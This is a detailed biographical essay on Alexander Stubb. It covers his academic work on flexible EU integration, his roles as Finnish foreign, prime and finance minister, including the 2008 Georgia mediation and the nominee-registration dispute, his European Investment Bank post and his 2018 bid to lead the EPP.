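# Alexander Stubb: career from EU researcher and Finnish minister to President of Finland

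## Studies and early work on European integration, up to 2008

Alexander Stubb (born 1968) is a Finnish politician and scholar of the European Union who became President of Finland on 1 March 2024. He wrote a doctoral thesis on how EU states can integrate at different paces, worked as an official in Brussels and sat in the European Parliament from 2004 to 2008. He then served as foreign minister, prime minister and finance minister for the National Coalition Party, Finland's main centre-right party. In 2026, he called for control of advanced AI.

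Finland's president leads foreign policy together with the government and commands the armed forces. The prime minister, usually at the head of a coalition, runs domestic and EU policy. The EU, the subject Stubb knows best, is therefore the prime minister's responsibility. Stubb told an audience at Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, that he does not go to EU summits for this reason, though he does handle NATO. Asked there about Ukraine's path into the EU, he said that he signs off on such a decision but does not make it. As foreign minister, he had held that the president did not need to attend EU summits alongside the prime minister.

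Stubb's early career involved two EU institutions, the European Commission and the European Parliament. The Commission proposes EU laws and checks that member states apply them. The Parliament, which voters elect directly, amends and passes most of those laws jointly with national government ministers.

### Furman, Paris and Bruges

Stubb went to Furman University in South Carolina on a golf scholarship. He had played for Finland and meant to turn professional, but after a year he gave up golf to concentrate on his studies, largely because of the political scientist Brent Nelsen. In *Ministeri Stubbin puhe College of Europessa* (2015), a speech he gave in English to students in Bruges, Stubb recalled that it all began at Furman in 1989, when he watched the Cold War end from the other side of the Atlantic.

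Nelsen taught him the competing theories of why European states integrate. Federalists such as John Pinder wanted states to build common institutions with real powers of government. Neofunctionalists such as Ernst Haas and Leon Lindberg argued that cooperation in one field creates practical pressure to cooperate in the next, so integration spreads without an overall plan. Andrew Moravcsik argued that national governments control the process and integrate only when a bargain suits interests at home.

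Stubb received his BA with highest honours in 1993. In 1994, he and Nelsen published an anthology on the theory and practice of integration. It had reached its fourth edition by 2014, according to his official curriculum vitae, *Alexander Stubb* (President of the Republic of Finland).

He also read political philosophy at odds with the mood of the time. Stubb (2026), in *Keynote address by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, delivered in Bruges that October, discussed a book he had read in a Furman class on American political thought, Reinhold Niebuhr's *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944). Niebuhr's children of light believe in moral ideas but underestimate self-interest, which his children of darkness understand well and exploit. On this view, a democracy needs both moral purpose and safeguards against people who would abuse power.

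Stubb said at Chatham House that he had firmly believed the "End of History" thesis of Francis Fukuyama, the American political scientist who argued that liberal democracy had no serious rival left. Stubb took it to mean that some 200 nations would gradually converge on liberal democracy, a social market economy and globalisation. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Стубб* (2026), reported that he told the Bruges students he had in a sense begun his studies in an age of light, while they were beginning theirs in an age of darkness. As a president addressing students, he had reason to draw the contrast sharply, though he gave the speech an optimistic title. There is little reason to doubt the Chatham House remark, because in it he admits that he was wrong about something important.

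After Furman, Stubb earned a diploma in French language and culture at the Sorbonne in 1994 and a master's degree in 1995 at the College of Europe in Bruges, a postgraduate school that trains many future EU officials. He stayed abroad partly because his American degree counted for little in Finland. When he called the Finnish education authorities, they told him it was not really worth anything there, though Helsinki University might credit him with a couple of courses. He decided to do the rest of his degrees in the English-speaking academic system.

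### Flexible integration

His master's thesis in Bruges was about flexible integration, also called differentiated integration, in which some EU states integrate further, faster or in other fields than the rest. He turned it into an article, "A Categorization of Differentiated Integration", which the *Journal of Common Market Studies* published in 1996. Stubb has openly acknowledged that luck played a part, as his supervisor, Simon Bulmer, also edited the journal.

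Politicians in the debate used a dozen overlapping labels. The article sorted the arrangements behind these labels by whether they varied in time, space or subject matter.

Multi-speed integration varies by time: all members accept the same aim, but some reach it later. Stubb's standard example is a country that cannot yet meet a requirement when it joins the EU and accepts it as an objective to meet later.

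Variable geometry differentiates integration by space. A group of states goes ahead in some field, and the others may stay outside permanently, with no expectation that all will catch up.

À la carte integration varies by subject matter, with each state picking the policies it wants. Stubb called this type a little more complex than the other two, but still fairly useful.

The euro fits all three types of integration, depending on the country. Stubb classifies it as variable geometry because it could never have started if every state had needed to agree, and he sets the British opt-out aside as "a different thing". But the treaties require most members to adopt the euro once their economies qualify. Eleven countries began in 1999 and Greece followed in 2001, which is multi-speed integration. Britain and Denmark negotiated a right never to join, which looks like à la carte. Sweden is formally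 a multi-speed case because it has no such right, but in practice it fits variable geometry because it has not taken the steps that would qualify it.

Schengen, the area without routine passport checks at internal borders, is a clearer case of variable geometry. Five states started it in 1985 outside the EU treaties, and Britain and Ireland stayed out when the Treaty of Amsterdam later moved it into EU law. But the two countries could ask to join individual parts, such as police cooperation, which is à la carte integration. The categories seem to describe one country's terms in one policy better than they describe whole policies.

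Stubb's doctorate applied these categories to an actual negotiation, the talks that produced the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997. He had worked on those talks for the Finnish foreign ministry, which he joined as a researcher in 1995, the year Finland entered the EU. He then returned to London to study at the London School of Economics, where William Wallace supervised his thesis, "Flexible Integration and the Amsterdam Treaty". He received his PhD in 1999. Wallace later counted him among the most outstanding of the school's Finnish students.

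The Amsterdam negotiators wrote "enhanced cooperation" into the treaties. It lets a group of member states use the EU's institutions to make rules that bind only themselves. The conditions were strict: the group had to include a majority of member states, act only as a last resort, respect the rights of those outside and stay open to states that wanted to join later.

Stubb argues for flexibility mainly because a union of many states otherwise moves at the pace of its most reluctant member. He returned to the subject at Chatham House on 17 March 2026, for what he said was roughly the first time in 25 years. His example was sanctions on Russia, where it is useful to be able to decide without Hungary because EU sanctions ordinarily need every government's consent.

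He also ties flexibility to enlargement. New members strain the EU's money, institutions and policies, and he argues that the Union has usually deepened its own integration before each round of admissions. The dates support this only loosely. The Maastricht Treaty came before Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995. But Spain and Portugal joined in January 1986, a few weeks before governments signed the Single European Act, which he pairs with their entry. The Lisbon Treaty took effect five years after the large eastern enlargement of 2004.

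One objection to differentiation is that it fragments the Union. If states can leave out whatever they dislike, the common body of law shrinks, and states outside the inner groups lose their say over decisions that still affect them. Stubb has shared some of this concern. In the 2015 speech he expected differentiation to grow, asked for a clearer division of tasks between "ins and outs", and worried that some members were starting to feel isolated.

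Stubb favours allowing flexibility under rules. He recalls that Finland proposed "Ten Commandments of Flexible Integration", conditions under which a group of member states may go ahead, and he argues that governments should use the tools already in the treaties before declaring something legally impossible. The record on enhanced cooperation supports him so far. Governments first used it in 2010, for divorce law, which did not threaten to break up the union. The deep divisions, over the euro and Schengen, came about through separate arrangements.

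Britain is a harder case because it left despite having opt-outs from both the euro and Schengen, and more freedom to choose than almost any other member. In a talk summarised in Chatham House's *Brexit was ‘a colossal mistake’, says President Stubb of Finland* (2026), Stubb argued that the EU should now build a flexible partnership with Britain. He added in discussion that, with hindsight, there should have been more flexibility from the beginning. This view has some merit. Immigration drove much of the Leave vote, and in 2004 Britain opened its labour market at once to workers from the new eastern members, while many other states delayed. Such delays were a form of multi-speed integration that Britain could have used but chose not to. No one knows whether using them would have changed the referendum twelve years later.

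In the 2026 talk, Stubb also distinguished between using flexibility inside the EU to advance a particular policy and using it with countries outside the EU, such as Britain or Turkey, to organise Europe as a whole. He now considers the second use more urgent.

### An official in Brussels

In 1999 Stubb moved to Finland's Permanent Representation to the EU, in effect its embassy in Brussels, as "deputy Antici". Anticis are the diplomats who assist each country's EU ambassador and take notes at summits. Stubb described his post as helper to the ambassador's real helper.

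The job put him close to large decisions while he was still junior. In *Keynote speech by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, given at a forum on EU enlargement, Stubb (2026) recalled working as a notetaker at the Helsinki summit of December 1999, where leaders agreed to open membership talks with six more countries and accepted Turkey as a candidate for the first time. He said the experience taught him that enlargement is a strategic choice about the shape of the continent, though on the surface it is a technical matter of negotiating chapters. This recollection suits the speech's argument for a new enlargement, but it also fits what he had been writing about, because a Union about to take in many poorer members had an immediate use for a theory of how countries could integrate at different speeds.

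He was also in the Finnish delegation that negotiated the Treaty of Nice, which leaders agreed in December 2000. By his account, the talks were mostly battles over institutions, and flexibility was a secondary matter that the treaty consolidated. The treaty's minimum of eight states for enhanced cooperation was more important than it looked, because eight was a majority of the fifteen members at the time but would be less than a third of today's 27. Afterwards he took about a month off to turn his thesis into a book, *Negotiating Flexibility in the European Union*, published in 2002.

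From 2001 to 2003 Stubb advised Romano Prodi, the President of the European Commission, and belonged to the Commission's task force on the European Convention. The Convention was an assembly of national and European politicians that drafted a constitution for the EU. French and Dutch voters rejected the text in 2005, but EU governments later put most of its content into the Lisbon Treaty. Stubb returned to the Finnish representation as a counsellor in 2003. He was also a visiting professor at the College of Europe from 2000 to 2007.

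Stubb's view of integration theory changed as he moved between research and practice. In 2015 he told students in Bruges that the theory had come to seem rather detached from negotiating power between institutions and member states, though he still thought it had been a wonderful preparation for politics.

### Member of the European Parliament

Stubb, a civil servant in his first campaign, stood for the National Coalition Party in the 2004 European election and won 115,225 votes, the second-highest total in Finland. He sat with the centre-right European People's Party and European Democrats group.

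In the European Parliament, Stubb was a member of the Committee on Budgetary Control, which examines how the EU spends its money, and a vice-chair of the Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection. He was only a substitute on the Committee on Constitutional Affairs, which covered his earlier specialty. He also belonged to the delegation that met members of the Turkish parliament.

In 2006 Stubb wrote a report on what the EU, which then had 20 official languages, spent on interpretation. He put the cost of written translation alone at 511 million euros in 2005 for the Parliament, the Commission and the Council together. He wanted users of these services to know what they cost and asked for some changes, but he defended the principle of multilingualism and called it one of the EU's main assets. Parliament adopted the report. It was not binding, so its effect depended on whether the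 institutions chose to act on it.

He also wrote for the general public. The publication list of the President of the Republic of Finland includes a Finnish diary of his first period as a member of the European Parliament, whose title translates as "Smile, you're in the EU!" (2005), and the second edition of a textbook on how the EU works (2008). He left Parliament in April 2008, when his party's chairman invited him to become foreign minister.

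### Federalist or functionalist

In 2015 Stubb said that some might call him a federalist. He described himself as an avid pro-European who often preferred more integration to less, and said that as a politician he tried to avoid academic definitions.

He did not expect the EU to become a federal state, because the member states would not allow it. Money, borders and security have traditionally belonged to the nation state. He also did not think the EU would ever reach a final form. He expected it to develop through a sequence of crisis, "mayhem" and then a decision to integrate a little further. This view rested on an idea he had learned from Nelsen, that integration in one area leads to pressure to integrate in another. He used nearly the same words at Chatham House in 2026, where he called the idea functionalism and recommended it for relations with Britain.

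Stubb seems to have kept the federalists' preference for more integration but taken his account of how it happens from Haas and Lindberg. This fits well with variable geometry, which needs no agreed goal, but less well with multi-speed integration, in which every member is supposed to have accepted the same goal from the start. If the EU has no end state, slower members can catch up only on individual policies.

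Stubb himself raised the more practical difficulty that governments agree the big steps among themselves and then present them to national parliaments to accept or reject. He told the students in 2015 that the answer to every crisis was more integration, and that decisions to integrate further often increased tensions among the public.

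## Foreign minister, prime minister and finance minister, 2008–2016

Stubb became foreign minister because the National Coalition Party had lost confidence in his predecessor, Ilkka Kanerva. The party's leader, Jyrki Katainen, removed him on 1 April 2008 after a gossip magazine printed Kanerva's suggestive text messages to an erotic dancer. According to Scally's *Finnish minister sacked over text messages to dancer*, Kanerva had denied the first reports and then said the messages were about a booking for a birthday party. Katainen praised Kanerva's work as minister but said he had shown a great lack of judgment.

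Stubb took office on 4 April. At his first press conference, which the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs summarised in *The new foreign minister hopes for continuity in foreign policy* (2008), he promised to continue his predecessors' policy. He said he saw Russia primarily as an opportunity for Finland and not as a threat, though he thought it had problems with democracy, the rule of law and freedom of expression. In August, he tried to help end the war between Russia and Georgia.

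### The OSCE and the war in Georgia

Stubb took over from Kanerva as 2008 chairman of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum of 56 states that included Russia, the United States and Georgia. The OSCE decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. It had about 200 staff in Georgia, including eight unarmed military officers who monitored the ceasefire in South Ossetia, a region that had broken away from Georgia in the early 1990s.

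*The Spirit of Helsinki 2.0*, by Taalas and Möttölä, gives a detailed account of Finland's OSCE chairmanship. It is partly an insider's account, because Janne Taalas was deputy head of the Finnish team that ran the chairmanship. As tension grew in the spring, Stubb issued increasingly sharp public warnings and asked the OSCE's military forum for expert advice. Georgia and Russia both invoked a procedure for consultations on unusual military activity. On 7 August, the OSCE mission arranged talks in the South Ossetian capital, Tskhinvali, but the South Ossetian negotiators did not turn up. Large-scale fighting began that evening. Georgian forces marched into South Ossetia, and Russia counterattacked.

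Stubb spent the next day phoning the parties and other foreign ministers. On 10 August, he flew to the Georgian capital, Tbilisi, with Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, whose country held the EU presidency. They used a French plane because the Finnish state did not own one and small private jets could not get insurance for a war zone. Stubb wrote a first draft of a peace plan on the way. "It was pure improvisation. There was no plan", he told Huhta (2008), in *Georgia*.

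Finnish diplomats who knew the region helped to turn the draft into a paper with four points, which President Mikheil Saakashvili of Georgia signed on 11 August. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported the points as Stubb listed them in Moscow:

- an immediate and unconditional ceasefire
- access for humanitarian aid
- a commitment not to use force or inflammatory rhetoric
- the withdrawal of all armed personnel to their positions before the fighting

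The paper also treated South Ossetia and Abkhazia, the other breakaway region, as part of Georgia. Russia rejected the plan less than an hour after Saakashvili signed it, according to DW's *War in the Caucasus*.

Stubb travelled by car to Armenia and flew on to Moscow overnight. On 12 August, he presented the paper to Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, but President Nicolas Sarkozy of France had come to negotiate with President Dmitry Medvedev directly. Their six-point agreement covered many of the same points on terms that favoured Russia. Georgian forces had to return to their permanent bases, while Russian forces had to pull back only to a line that would prevent new fighting. Russian peacekeepers could also take unspecified "additional measures" until an international force arrived.

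Accounts differ on how much Stubb contributed. Taalas and Möttölä write that his work with Kouchner provided a foundation for Sarkozy's mediation. On the plane home, Stubb told Huhta there was no point in imagining that Finland had been a great peace-builder, and he stressed France's weight as a nuclear power and permanent member of the UN Security Council. Stubb's version seems closer to the truth. He and Kouchner obtained Georgia's early commitment to a ceasefire, but Russia made its deal with Sarkozy.

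The OSCE had its clearest success a week later, on 19 August, when its members agreed to send up to 100 more military monitors to the areas next to South Ossetia, 20 of them immediately. In an OSCE statement that day, Stubb said he hoped the decision would help carry out the ceasefire, open humanitarian corridors and prepare for the return of refugees. The UN Security Council failed to agree on a resolution on Georgia the same day.

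The other 80 monitors needed a second decision because Russia had opposed sending all of them immediately, Civil Georgia reported in *OSCE to Immediately Deploy 20 Monitors in 'Areas Adjacent to S.Ossetia'*. On 26 August, Russia recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent states, which made agreement much harder. A month later, at the UN Security Council's *5982nd meeting* (2008), Stubb was still "cautiously hopeful" about the 80 monitors and about getting the original eight back into South Ossetia, but neither happened during his chairmanship.

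He had more success with a proposal for the UN, the EU and the OSCE to jointly convene talks with the parties. The talks opened in Geneva in October and gave the parties a place to meet, but did not settle the status of the two regions.

In December, a record 47 foreign ministers came to Helsinki for the OSCE's annual meeting. They adopted 13 decisions but no joint political declaration. Lavrov complained that OSCE observers had warned their superiors of a Georgian attack but that the warning had not reached all members. Kouchner conceded that the early-warning system had not worked properly, according to DW's *Close But No Cigar* (2008).

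The chairmanship ended with the loss of the OSCE's mission in Georgia. Finland had proposed separate field offices for Georgia and South Ossetia under one special representative in Vienna, or else a three-month extension. Russia rejected any link between the two offices, and the other members would not accept terms that implied recognition of South Ossetia. The OSCE (2008) announced on 22 December that the mission would close. The US State Department, in *U.S. Statement on Closure of OSCE Mission in Georgia* (2008), credited Finland's "patient diplomacy" with winning over the vast majority of members and accused Russia of an effective veto. A chairman could probably have done little about this, since compromise wording could not hide the disagreement over whether South Ossetia was a country.

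### The August 2008 speech

In an address to Finland's ambassadors on 25 August, *Foreign Minister Stubb outlined challenges of a turning point in world politics* (2008), Stubb argued that the war was a turning point in international politics, that it challenged the international system and that it would alter Finland's own foreign policy. The address became known as the 08-08-08 speech, after the date he used for the start of the war.

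Stubb argued that two systems now overlapped. In politics, the nation-state and power politics were returning as international organisations lost influence. The economy was still globalising, and Finnish investment in Russia had doubled in the first half of 2008. He asked whether nationalist politics would eventually pull the economy in the same direction. He also said that Russia's elections had cast doubt on Fukuyama's "End of History" prediction, so by then he had given up at least part of his early belief in it.

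Stubb still did not think Russia posed a military threat to Finland. But Russia had shown it was willing and able to use its army as an instrument of foreign policy, and justified this by a doctrine of protecting Russians abroad. He wanted a stronger EU defence policy, closer Nordic cooperation and more frequent security reviews than the government's report every four years.

His practical advice in 2008 was milder than the diagnosis. Finland rejected sanctions against Russia before an emergency EU summit on the war, and Stubb complained of "a little too much testosterone" in the debate (Scally, *Finland rejects sanctions against Russia ahead of key EU summit*).

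### NATO and military non-alignment

Finland had a policy of military non-alignment and belonged to no military alliance. It relied on its own conscript army and was not covered by NATO's collective defence, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. But Finland cooperated with NATO, and its governments kept open the option of applying to join.

Stubb had long favoured NATO membership. In the August speech, he called non-alignment an illusion and said it had not helped in Georgia, where his authority came from the OSCE chairmanship. He argued that NATO had stabilised the countries that joined it and would have done the same for Georgia, and he asked where the Baltic states would be if they had stayed outside Western integration. He also said NATO was becoming more of a political organisation. After attending a meeting of its foreign ministers, he said the discussion,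 and even the participants, were nearly the same as in the EU.

But he did not propose an application. He said membership "should be considered", but that it was too early to decide. He told Scally that the war should not prompt Finland to join NATO, because the debate would probably be too emotional.

A day later, President Tarja Halonen responded to Stubb that foreign policy should be based on consensus and a long-term view, and pointed out that Finland was one of the few European countries able to defend its territory by military means (Office of the President of Finland, *President Halonen at the ambassador seminar*, 2008). Prime Minister Matti Vanhanen said that Russia's actions did not justify seriously considering NATO membership. Most Finns opposed joining, and Jutta Urpilainen, the leader of the opposition Social Democrats, said that policy on non-alignment must follow the majority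 of the public.

Supporters of NATO membership also argued that Russia had attacked Georgia because Georgia had no allies bound to defend it, while opponents thought Georgia had brought trouble on itself by seeking to join. Both had a point. NATO had promised Georgia eventual membership in April 2008 without giving a date, so Georgia had angered Russia without gaining any protection. A Finnish application would likewise have brought some risk immediately and protection only later. As long as Stubb himself saw no military threat to Finland, he had a reasonable case for joining but a weak one for joining quickly.

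Stubb's speech caused a stir. His adviser Jori Arvonen said they had written it knowing the reaction it could provoke, according to *Cablegate* (2008), a leaked confidential cable from the US Embassy in Helsinki. Vanhanen dismissed the NATO remarks as the view of Stubb's party and chided him for presenting them to ambassadors. Stubb then denied in parliament that he had questioned the government's common position. The embassy concluded that NATO membership would have to wait at least until Halonen left office.

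Finnish officials told the embassy that voters would change their minds once the government had decided, as they had over joining the EU. The officials also thought a similar war in Ukraine would worry Finns more, because Finns knew Ukraine better. They were right about Ukraine, and Finland joined NATO in April 2023 after Russia's full-scale invasion, but public opinion shifted before most political leaders changed their positions.

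### The European Institute of Peace

Stubb and Carl Bildt, the Swedish foreign minister, proposed an independent European institute for conflict resolution and mediation in a plan that the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs published in a press release on 3 September 2010. The two ministers argued that traditional diplomacy was not always enough, and that non-governmental organisations now held much of the expertise in mediation, which decision-makers could not always use. The institute would train Europeans for this work and support mediation around the world, including by the UN. EU states and institutions would pay for it, and European countries outside the EU could take part.

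Stubb had drafted a peace plan on a plane, so he had good reason to want such expertise ready in advance. A group of European states founded the institute in Brussels in 2014. It is much smaller than the EU's own diplomatic service, and it could not have removed the main obstacle in Georgia, Russia's refusal to agree.

### Trade, peace and sanctions

Stubb entered the Finnish parliament in the April 2011 election, in which his party came first. The Social Democrats took the foreign ministry in the coalition talks, so Stubb became minister for European affairs and foreign trade in Katainen's government.

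Stubb believed that trade made countries less likely to fight. During the protests in Ukraine in the winter of 2013–14, he called money the best peace mediator and said it deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 despite its large trade with the EU, and the EU imposed sanctions.

As prime minister, Stubb defended the EU's sanctions on Russia in a speech that September, *Pääministeri Stubbin puhe Berliinissä* (2014). He argued that Europeans had built peace by economic means, so it was logical to defend it the same way. He denied that this was a trade war. He said the EU would add or remove sanctions only in response to Russia's actions on the ground, regardless of its counter-measures. He asked for patience because sanctions need time to work, and he still thought business links and personal contacts could ultimately be the best guarantee of peace.

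He also recalled that many people had accused him of overreacting to Georgia in 2008 and said they no longer thought so. This was fair with regard to his diagnosis, but he had changed his mind about sanctions, which he had opposed over Georgia and now called "exactly the right thing" over Ukraine.

His two positions on trade are more compatible than they look, since both assume that governments care about economic loss. But they share a weakness, because if the prospect of losing trade had not kept Russia out of Crimea, there was limited reason to expect that losing some of it would make Russia leave. Sanctions could still make the war more costly and deter further attacks. They did not return Crimea to Ukraine or prevent the 2022 invasion, though Russia might have gone further sooner without them.

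### Prime minister

In May 2014, Stubb stood for the European Parliament and won 148,190 votes, the most of any candidate in Finland and nearly twice as many as the runner-up. He did not take the seat. Katainen was leaving for the European Commission, and the party needed a new leader who would also become prime minister.

The party voted in Lahti on 14 June. Stubb led the first round with 337 votes, ahead of Paula Risikko, the minister of social affairs and health, and Jan Vapaavuori, the minister of economic affairs. He beat Risikko in the second round by 500.4 to 349.2.

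Stubb's government took office on 24 June, with the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Swedish People's Party and the Christian Democrats as partners. The coalition ranged from left to right and had less than a year until the next election. The economy had been shrinking since 2012.

The Greens left Stubb's government within three months of its formation over plans for a nuclear power plant. Fennovoima, a Finnish company, wanted to build the plant at Hanhikivi in northern Finland with a reactor from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. A majority of ministers backed the revised plan in September, and the Greens' departure left the government with only 101 of the 200 seats in parliament. Approving the plan was hard to reconcile with the speech Stubb gave in Berlin the same month. It did not conflict with EU sanctions, which did not cover nuclear power, but it would make Finland depend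 on the Russian state for a large project lasting decades.

Stubb's government also failed to reform health and social care. Finland's more than 300 municipalities were responsible for these services, and many were too small to carry the cost of an ageing population. A cross-party agreement made before Stubb became prime minister proposed giving the responsibility to five large regions, with the municipalities still paying. In early 2015, parliament's Constitutional Law Committee found that this arrangement conflicted with municipal self-government and could burden some municipalities far more than others. The parties could not fix the bill before the election and abandoned it in March.

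In the parliamentary election on 19 April 2015, the opposition Centre Party came first with 21.1% of the vote and 49 seats. Stubb's National Coalition Party won 18.2% and 37 seats, seven fewer than in 2011. It fell to third place in parliament, behind the nationalist Finns Party, which won 38 seats with 17.7% of the vote. The Social Democrats won 16.5% and 34 seats, a loss of eight.

Stubb's leadership probably explains only part of this result. The other large governing party lost more seats than his, while the Greens gained five after leaving the government. Voters seem to have punished the coalition as a whole.

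### Finance minister

Stubb became finance minister in the government that Centre Party leader Juha Sipilä formed with the Finns Party and the National Coalition Party on 29 May 2015. Stubb demanded "structural reforms, structural reforms and more structural reforms". The government planned to reduce annual public spending by about 4 billion euros by 2019, partly through cuts to education and welfare benefits. It also pressed unions and employers for an agreement to lower labour costs.

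Supporters of this policy argued that Finland had lost competitiveness and, as a euro member, could not devalue its currency. Critics replied that the cuts fell on people who had not caused the problem, and that reducing education spending would harm growth later. Stubb's manner made the policy harder to defend. When he and Sipilä bumped fists after a press conference on a labour agreement, many people took it as mockery of the unions.

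The third Greek bailout, in the summer of 2015, divided the government Stubb had just joined. Greece needed up to 86 billion euros in new loans from the euro area's rescue fund, and the Finns Party had built much of its support on opposing such loans. Stubb demanded strict conditions in the talks, and Finland accepted the programme in August. Under the fund's emergency rules, an 85% majority could have approved the loans, so Finland could not have blocked them alone and would still have shared the risk.

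The most damaging dispute was over nominee registration of shares. Foreign investors in Finnish companies could already hold shares through an account in the name of a bank or other intermediary, which keeps the real owner's name off the public shareholder register. Stubb wanted to let Finnish investors do the same. Supporters expected the change to simplify cross-border trading, while opponents feared it would help people hide assets and avoid tax.

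In November 2015, Stubb told parliament that about 90% of the expert statements on the plan supported it. The true figure was about 10%. Opponents accused him of lying, and several people complained to the Chancellor of Justice, Jaakko Jonkka, who oversees the legality of ministers' actions. Jonkka found that the error was not deliberate and called it an unfortunate but understandable result of a fast-moving debate.

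The finding cleared Stubb of dishonesty. It helped him less politically, because he had reported the balance of expert opinion on his own ministry's proposal as the reverse of what it was, and the opponents had read the statements correctly.

### Defeat in 2016

In the spring of 2016, Petteri Orpo, the interior minister, and Elina Lepomäki, a member of parliament, challenged Stubb for the leadership of their party. On 11 June, Orpo defeated him in the second round by 441 votes to 361.

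Critics blamed Stubb's conduct, pointing to careless tweets, the fist bump and the mistaken figure, and said he seemed indifferent to the people the cuts would hurt. Stubb gave his own version of his career in *Alex* (2017), an autobiography he wrote with Karo Hämäläinen.

His style cannot be the whole explanation, because he had been just as informal and outspoken two years earlier, when he won the European election and the party leadership. But his job had changed. As foreign minister, he could provoke a debate about NATO with little harm to his supporters, but as finance minister he was taking money from voters, and the same informality looked like a lack of concern. He had also lost an election by then, so the party had less reason to forgive his mistakes.

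Orpo took over the finance ministry and offered Stubb his old post as minister for European affairs and foreign trade. Stubb declined and stayed on as an ordinary member of parliament.

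## European bank, university post and the 2024 election

Stubb left the Finnish parliament in July 2017 for the European Investment Bank (EIB) in Luxembourg. He later said he had no interest in returning to Finnish politics, though he might want to lead the European Commission or the European Council, where EU leaders meet. He sought the Commission presidency in 2018 and lost heavily. He did not run for office in Finland again until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had changed what voters wanted from a president.

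### The European Investment Bank

The EU's member states own the European Investment Bank (EIB). Their backing lets it borrow cheaply, mostly by selling bonds, and lend to companies, cities and public bodies on good terms. The bank's *2023 Activity Report* (2023) describes the EIB Group as the world's biggest multilateral lender, with about 10% of its investment outside the EU.

A president and eight vice-presidents form the bank's Management Committee, which runs the bank day to day, prepares lending and borrowing decisions for the board of directors and ensures that staff carry them out. The member states' economy and finance ministers appoint the committee's members, but the members answer only to the bank, according to the European Investment Bank. Stubb had been one of those ministers, serving as Finland's governor of the bank while he was finance minister.

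Finland shared its turn on the committee with Austria, Sweden and the three Baltic states. Jan Vapaavuori, whom Stubb had beaten for the party leadership in 2014, held the post until he resigned in June 2017. Finland's finance minister, by then Petteri Orpo, had the right to propose a successor. Orpo had replaced Stubb as party leader and finance minister a year earlier, so the nomination suited both men. It gave Stubb a senior European job and removed a former leader from Orpo's parliamentary group.

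Stubb started in August 2017. He oversaw the bank's operations in Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden, and in several countries outside the EU, according to the bank's announcement, which a transatlantic business chamber reposted as EACCNY's *Alexander Stubb is new Vice-President of the European Investment Bank* (2017). His speaker's biography for the European Economic Congress, a conference in Poland, places some of those other countries in Eastern Europe. It also lists his policy fields:

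- funding and treasury, which covers how the bank borrows and manages its money
- the EU's long-term budget
- security and defence
- corporate responsibility
- gender equality, diversity and inclusion

The defence role was mostly limited to looking for technology with both civilian and military uses, because the bank did not finance weapons at the time.

The committee acts collectively, so it is hard to credit Stubb personally with much of what the bank did. He also served for less time than most vice-presidents, whose normal term is six years. His mandate ended on 27 January 2020, when Thomas Östros of Sweden succeeded him (European Investment Bank, 2020).

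### The Crisis Management Initiative

In 2017, Martti Ahtisaari asked Stubb to chair the board of the Crisis Management Initiative, a private mediation organisation that Ahtisaari had founded after his term as President of Finland. Its best-known success was the 2005 agreement between the Indonesian government and the Free Aceh Movement, which ended a separatist war of almost thirty years. Ahtisaari won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2008, partly for that work.

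A private mediator can meet armed groups that governments refuse to recognise and test ideas without committing any state to them. But it cannot offer security guarantees or threaten sanctions, so it usually needs governments to back whatever the parties agree. Stubb and Carl Bildt had made a similar case for using expertise outside government when they proposed the European Institute of Peace.

Stubb held the post from November 2017 until February 2024. As non-executive chairman, he supervised the organisation and shared his contacts, while its staff mediated. The position kept him involved in peace work through two changes of job and associated him with Ahtisaari, whom he has called his role model among Finnish presidents.

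### The 2018 lead-candidate contest

On 2 October 2018, Stubb announced that he wanted to be the lead candidate of the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right alliance that includes his party. A lead candidate, or *Spitzenkandidat* in German, is the person a European party puts forward for President of the European Commission. The treaties require EU leaders to take the European Parliament election into account when proposing a president, and Parliament then votes on their choice. In 2014, the EPP won the most seats and its lead candidate, Jean-Claude Juncker, became president, but EU leaders had never accepted that they must choose a lead candidate.

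His only opponent was Manfred Weber, a Bavarian conservative who led the EPP's group in Parliament. Reuters' *Dethroned at home, Finland's Stubb lives and breathes Europe* (2018) described Stubb as "too sporty, too international and too outspoken for his small country". This is a generous explanation of his 2016 defeat because it leaves out his record as finance minister. His party, the National Coalition Party (Kokoomus), nominated him despite that defeat. Orpo was the first of five Nordic and Baltic party leaders to sign the endorsement in Kokoomus' *Our choice for President of the European Commission is Alex Stubb*.

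Stubb built his campaign on European values such as the rule of law, equality and tolerance. Euronews' *Raw Politics* (2018) reported that he saw dangers to them from Russia, from China and from within the EPP. The obvious target was Fidesz, the party of Hungarian prime minister Viktor Orbán, which was then an EPP member.

Stubb published an eight-page programme on 17 October, which Buthion summarised in *Who will be the EPP Spitzenkandidat at the European elections?* He wanted Europe to be carbon-neutral by 2045. He also called for a European Monetary Fund, faster progress on a banking union and "a true Security and Defence Union". The programme had few detailed measures because he thought they would be counterproductive at that stage.

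His migration proposals were the closest to his old research. He proposed asylum centres outside the EU and stronger border protection, followed by either a quota of humanitarian admissions for each member state or "flexible solidarity", which would let states help in different ways, such as investing in jobs in Africa. Flexible solidarity resembles what he had called à la carte integration in 1996, and it has the weakness critics see in that model, because every government might prefer to pay and leave the admissions to others.

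Weber presented himself as a bridge builder. According to Heitz's *XVI EPP Congress in Helsinki*, Weber promised five million jobs through trade deals and a stronger single market, 10,000 more officers for the EU border agency Frontex, and joint research to cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He also ruled out EU membership for Turkey, which Stubb had supported in 2010.

Stubb's and Weber's programmes overlapped on trade, borders and innovation, so the contest was largely about how the EPP should treat its right wing. Eunews placed Weber on the right of the party and open to dialogue with populists, and Stubb in its small progressive wing. This slightly exaggerates the gap, because Weber said he would talk to anyone who respected the Union's fundamental values, and in September 2018 he had voted in Parliament to start proceedings against Hungary over the rule of law.

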